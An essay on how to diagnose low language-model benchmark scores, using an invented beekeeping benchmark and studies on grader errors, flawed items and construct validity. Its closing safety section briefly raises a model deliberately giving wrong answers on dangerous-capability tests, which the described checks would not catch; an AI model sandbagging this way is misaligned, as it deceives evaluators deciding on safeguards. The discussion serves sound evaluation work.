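TasteVal is meant to isolate one ability, but most low scores come from benchmarks that mix several. Five checks can narrow down the cause of such a score. A reader can audit a sample of the answers, retest the model with the facts supplied, vary the length of the tasks, compare the model with experts who are allowed to look things up, and see whether other tests of the same ability give similar results. The audit has to come first because the other checks rely on the answer key and the grader.

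Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about beekeeping and a model gets 30 of them right. Some questions ask for a date, such as when a new queen will emerge. Others ask what a beekeeper should do, for instance about a weak colony in October. (The benchmark and all its results are invented.)

### Audit accepted answers as well as rejected ones

Experts audit the beekeeping benchmark, ideally without knowing which answers the grader accepted. They find:

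| | Grader accepted | Grader rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Sound item, right answer | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Sound item, wrong answer | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

One flawed question is how many days a honeybee takes to develop. The answer key gives 21, which is correct for workers, but queens take about 16 days and drones 24. Another is how much honey a colony needs for the winter. The question doesn't specify the climate, so the model earns the point by guessing which country the writer had in mind.

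The corrected score leaves out the flawed items and restores the points lost to grader errors:

(30 − 5 + 10) / (100 − 30) = 35/70 = 50%

If the experts had read only the rejected answers, they would have missed five flawed items and arrived at 40/75, or 53%. On a benchmark with lenient grading, such as SWE-bench, they would also have to subtract wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

Auditing a small sample gives only a rough correction. An auditor who reads a random 20 of the 70 rejected answers should find about seven flawed items, but the estimated share of flawed items could be nearly 20 percentage points too high or too low. It is best to sample accepted and rejected answers separately, because that share usually differs between them.

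Even a correct answer to a clear question may not show the intended ability. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. The problem asks for the smallest positive whole number that does not appear in any problem statement at a particular 2023 contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 correctly answered 22. It may have seen the papers in training or guessed.

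If the reviewers are right, an audit can show how much of a low score comes from faulty grading, but not why the model got 35 sound questions wrong.

### Use statistics to find suspect items

Reading every item in a large benchmark takes a lot of work. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, narrow the search to items with odd patterns of right and wrong answers. If an average score is a good summary of ability, models that get one item right should tend to do better on the others. An item that weak models pass and strong models fail breaks this pattern, so it is worth checking.

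The method was tested on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts then read the 50 items in each benchmark that looked most suspicious. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws.

In one flagged item from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, models have to work out the total price of some ice lollies and ice creams. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Another item, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, is a request for a story about a scheming South Asian businesswoman, with the slang word "bird" used for her. Models that took the slang literally and wrote about birds got better marks.

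The 84% covers only the most suspicious items in one benchmark, so it does not estimate how many items are flawed overall. The method also misses some flaws, such as a wrong answer key that makes every model fail an item, because the statistics rely on differences between strong and weak models. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

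An unusual item may also be sound. Suppose most of the beekeeping questions involve calculating dates, but one is about whether to open a hive on a cold, bright day to check the bees' food. Models that are good at calculation might do worse on it than some weaker models. The statistics would then flag the question, even though it may be one of the few that test judgement. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that sound items can look odd when a benchmark tests several abilities. Deleting every flagged item would make the benchmark more uniform, but it might then measure fewer of the abilities that matter.

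Language models can also check the questions themselves for faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used them to audit 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The models looked for questions that were already online, could be answered from the options alone by a superficial trick, or broke any of 19 rules teachers use when writing exam questions.

Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two of the writing rules and 83% on the others. Removing the badly written questions moved some models two places up or down the ranking. Some of the eight-point gap may be because the badly written questions were also harder.

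These automatic judgements are not reliable enough to replace human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model's agreement with human labels ranged from 0.44 for online items to 0.61 for tricks. A question can also break a writing rule and still be useful. Every sampled item in the HellaSwag benchmark broke at least two rules, but the models still averaged 78% on it.

Repairs to a benchmark can also introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro made an older benchmark harder by adding wrong options written by a language model. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it gives off certain particles, and the answer is "zero". One of the added options, "does not change", means the same thing but is marked wrong.

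### Have another grader mark the same answers

Changing the grader can reveal errors even if nobody rereads the questions. Ballon and colleagues cleaned up Omni-MATH and had the same answers to 4,181 problems marked by Omni-Judge, a small language model trained to grade this benchmark, and by GPT-5 mini, a stronger general model.

| Model | Marked by Omni-Judge | Marked by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
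| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first with one grader and third, just behind GPT-5, with the other. To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians read 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. Excluding flawed items, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases, usually because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. The graders disagreed on only 8% of GPT-5's answers, so 96.4% is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate.

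GPT-5's total differed by just one percentage point between the two graders because most of their disagreements cancelled out. The totals imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Comparing only the totals would have made it look as if the graders almost always agreed.

The choice of grader mattered more on harder problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two graders' scores differed by about three points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 on the hardest quarter. Part of the model's apparent decline on hard problems under the weaker grader therefore came from the grading.

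A better grader does not fix a flawed problem. Some Omni-MATH problems were missing a diagram, and for 28 of them GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong. Two graders can also agree on a wrong mark, so comparing them helps to choose which answers to audit but cannot replace the audit.

### Supply the facts and test again

The audit of the beekeeping benchmark left 35 wrong answers to sound questions. The next step is to ask those questions again with the relevant facts in the prompt, such as how long a queen takes to develop. The model now answers 20 correctly, so missing facts do not explain the other 15 errors.

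Without the audit, this test would have been misleading. After supplying facts for all 70 rejected answers, the reader might still have seen 50 rejections and could easily have blamed them all on poor reasoning, even though 25 came from flawed items, ten from grader errors and only 15 from real failures.

In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend testing background knowledge directly, and adjusting the scores, when a benchmark needs that knowledge but isn't meant to measure it.

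Some of the 20 recovered answers may come from the second try rather than from the added facts. To check, the reader can also ask the 35 questions again without the facts. If the model solves five that way, the facts may account for only about 15 of the 20.

The model may also have known a fact without realising that it needed it. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) tests models on questions that require knowing every fact in a limited set and reasoning about those facts. It finds that missing knowledge alone does not explain the low scores, and that some failures involve trouble recognising or applying what the model knows. If a note tells the model that a queen bee takes 16 days to develop, it supplies a fact but also hints that the model should add 16 days to a date.

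Asking for the fact separately helps tell these cases apart. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) pairs each question about clinical trials with another that tests the facts needed to answer it. If the beekeeping model correctly gives "16 days" when asked directly but used the wrong figure in its original answer, it had stored the fact and failed to use it.

The reader could also reduce the hint by supplying a whole chapter from a beekeeping handbook, so that the model has to pick out the relevant facts itself. But a long prompt can create new difficulties. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found that models reasoned less well as the amount of text grew. In one task, a model looked at the first 100 products in a catalogue, assumed that it had seen them all and wrongly concluded that nothing suitable was for sale. It is therefore worth trying both a short note and a full chapter. (Matched problems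 like those in IsoSci avoid such hints altogether, but are hard to write well.)

A model that fails with the facts in the prompt has not necessarily reasoned poorly either. *CLBench-V* (2026) reports that some models overlook or misapply the supplied information, some rely on what they remember even when that information contradicts it, and some break a rule about the answer's format. *CL-bench* (2026) describes similar format failures in which the reasoning was sound. Somebody therefore has to read the 15 remaining responses.

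### Vary the length but not the facts

Nine of the 15 questions ask for an inspection schedule for a dozen hives, each with a queen due on a different date. When the reader cuts each question down to one hive and supplies the same facts, the model gets all nine right. It therefore had the facts and a method that works for one hive, but something went wrong when the task got longer.

The adding game described earlier is a cleaner version of this test, because only the number of steps changes. Large models stayed accurate for more steps than smaller ones, although nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. As *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out, extra knowledge can't explain this advantage, since the task requires none. A bigger model may therefore score higher on a long task simply because it makes fewer slips.

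Longer tasks can also require more planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested models on questions that require following a chain of links through a large collection of facts. Accuracy fell quickly as the chains got longer, but the models typically went wrong within the first few choices and rarely recovered. They did better when they looked ahead before each choice. These results suggest that the failures came from bad planning rather than random slips adding up.

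In the beekeeping example, the reader can distinguish slips from poor planning by giving the model a correct order of work for all 12 hives. If it still gets dates wrong, and in different places each time, slips are the likely cause. If it now produces the right schedule, it probably had trouble planning the work.

This check is less useful for judgement, because shortening a question may change what the solver has to weigh. For example, if a question about whether to save a weak bee colony no longer mentions the strong colony next to it, the solver loses the option of combining the two.

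### Compare with experts who may look things up

The six remaining questions all ask for advice, so the next step is to have experienced beekeepers answer them. They should be allowed to use their handbooks, because the aim is to compare judgement rather than memory.

This comparison is fair only if the model and the beekeepers have the same access to the facts. Suppose the beekeepers answer 45 of the 70 sound questions correctly from memory (64%) and 60 with their handbooks (86%). The model scored 50% from memory and would score 79% with the facts, if it kept its earlier correct answers. Comparing the model's 50% with the beekeepers' 86% would give a misleading gap of 36 points. The gap is 14 points when both work from memory and seven when both have the facts, and a seven-point gap on 70 questions could easily be due to chance.

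Many benchmarks offer no human comparison at all. Bean and colleagues found one in only 32% of the papers they reviewed.

The beekeepers agree with the answer key on four of the six advice questions. They split evenly on the other two, even after consulting their books. One is whether to combine a small colony with its neighbour in October or try to keep it alive until spring. Unless there is a good reason to prefer the key's answer, these two questions should count as flawed, which changes the model's corrected score from 35/70 to 35/68, or 51%.

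The other four questions are the best evidence of poor judgement, but the experts' agreement does not prove that the answer key is right. Experts can share a bad habit, as with script concordance tests. Outcomes, such as whether the colonies survived, are a better check where they are available.

If the benchmark has only eight sound questions about judgement, four failures mean the model failed half of them. With so few questions, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The checks show that most of the 70 original rejections had other causes, but they reveal very little about the model's judgement. Measuring that would take a new test with many more sound questions about judgement.

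### See whether other tests agree

A score is more convincing if it agrees with other measures of the same ability. Suppose ten models take the beekeeping benchmark, and beekeepers separately rate the models' advice about real hives. If the benchmark measures the ability to advise beekeepers, the same models should do well on both. If its scores correlate more closely with scores on a trivia test than with the beekeepers' ratings, it probably measures mostly recall.

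Agreement between two benchmarks can also be misleading, because they may share questions or a faulty grader. Newer and larger models also tend to do better at almost everything, so even unrelated tests may rank models in a similar order. It therefore helps to check that the two benchmarks' scores agree less with tests of other abilities than with each other. In Bean and colleagues' review, 35% of the papers compared their results with another benchmark for something similar.

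What such a comparison can prove depends on what test validity means. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of it.

- The causal account, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the ability really exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.
- The inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, asks whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the score.
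- The nomological account, from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, defines an ability partly by how it relates to other abilities. A test is valid if its scores show those relationships.

To apply the nomological account to reasoning, researchers would first specify how reasoning should relate to other abilities. For example, a theory of human intelligence might predict that reasoning ability correlates with working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) but has little correlation with emotional intelligence. They would then test many models on all three abilities and check whether the scores correlate as predicted.

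Freiesleben prefers this account for language models. The causal account requires showing that something like "reasoning" exists inside a model, and researchers have so far mostly identified mechanisms for much narrower behaviour. The inferential account avoids that problem but does little to define what reasoning is.

The main difficulty is interpreting scores that don't fit the theory. If models that reason well score poorly on working memory, one of the tests may be bad, or the theory, which was developed for people, may not apply to language models. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That seems sensible given the error rates in mathematics and physics benchmarks, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark could never discover that the theory was wrong.

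The three accounts are also useful for different purposes. Supplying facts or shortening a task is an experiment, so it can provide causal evidence about why a model failed a question, even if nobody knows what "judgement" is inside a model. Comparing scores across tests helps to decide whether "judgement" is a good name for what the benchmark measures. The inferential account is useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, because it is about whether the score supports that decision.

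Benchmark designers could make these checks easier. A review by Bean and colleagues, involving 29 experts, found that 48% of the papers' definitions were contested or had no agreed meaning. At least 27% of the papers chose some of their items because they were easy to obtain. These percentages are approximate, because most papers had only one reviewer and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that had two.

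The review recommends that designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors and explain why the test is valid.

Representative items are hard to choose. The mathematics contest AIME forbids calculators, so its writers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do with larger numbers. GSM8K's designers dealt with a similar problem by giving their model a calculator, so that arithmetic slips would not hide good reasoning, but they did not analyse the remaining errors.

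### What a falsely low score means for safety

Companies also use benchmarks to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI says its evaluations inform such decisions and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent how safe a model is. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them, but leaves the method largely undefined. Companies therefore have to decide for themselves how carefully to check a low score.

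Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skills. If 42% of the items are flawed, as on the first version of FrontierMath, a model that solves 95% of the sound items may score only 55%. The company would release the model without the safeguards, although it has nearly all the skills the test was meant to detect.

A low score due to missing facts is not very reassuring either, because a criminal can give the model a manual or let it search the web. In the beekeeping example, supplying the facts raised the corrected score from 50% to 79%. If the subject were hacking, 79% would be the more relevant figure. Slips may also be easy to overcome, since a user can split a long task into short ones or run a program that catches mistakes. Poor judgement is a stronger limit, but a skilled person could make the important decisions and leave the rest to the model.

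A safety test should therefore measure what a model can do with good tools, the relevant facts and several attempts. None of the checks above would reliably detect a model that deliberately gave wrong answers.

When a high score is meant to show that a model is safe, a falsely high score is more dangerous than a falsely low one. In the AIR-Bench example, models got better marks because they misunderstood a harmful request, and they might have complied if the user had written "woman" instead of "bird". Auditors with little time should start with the grading mistakes that would make a dangerous model look safe. These are among the rejected answers on a test of hacking skills, and among the accepted answers on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests.
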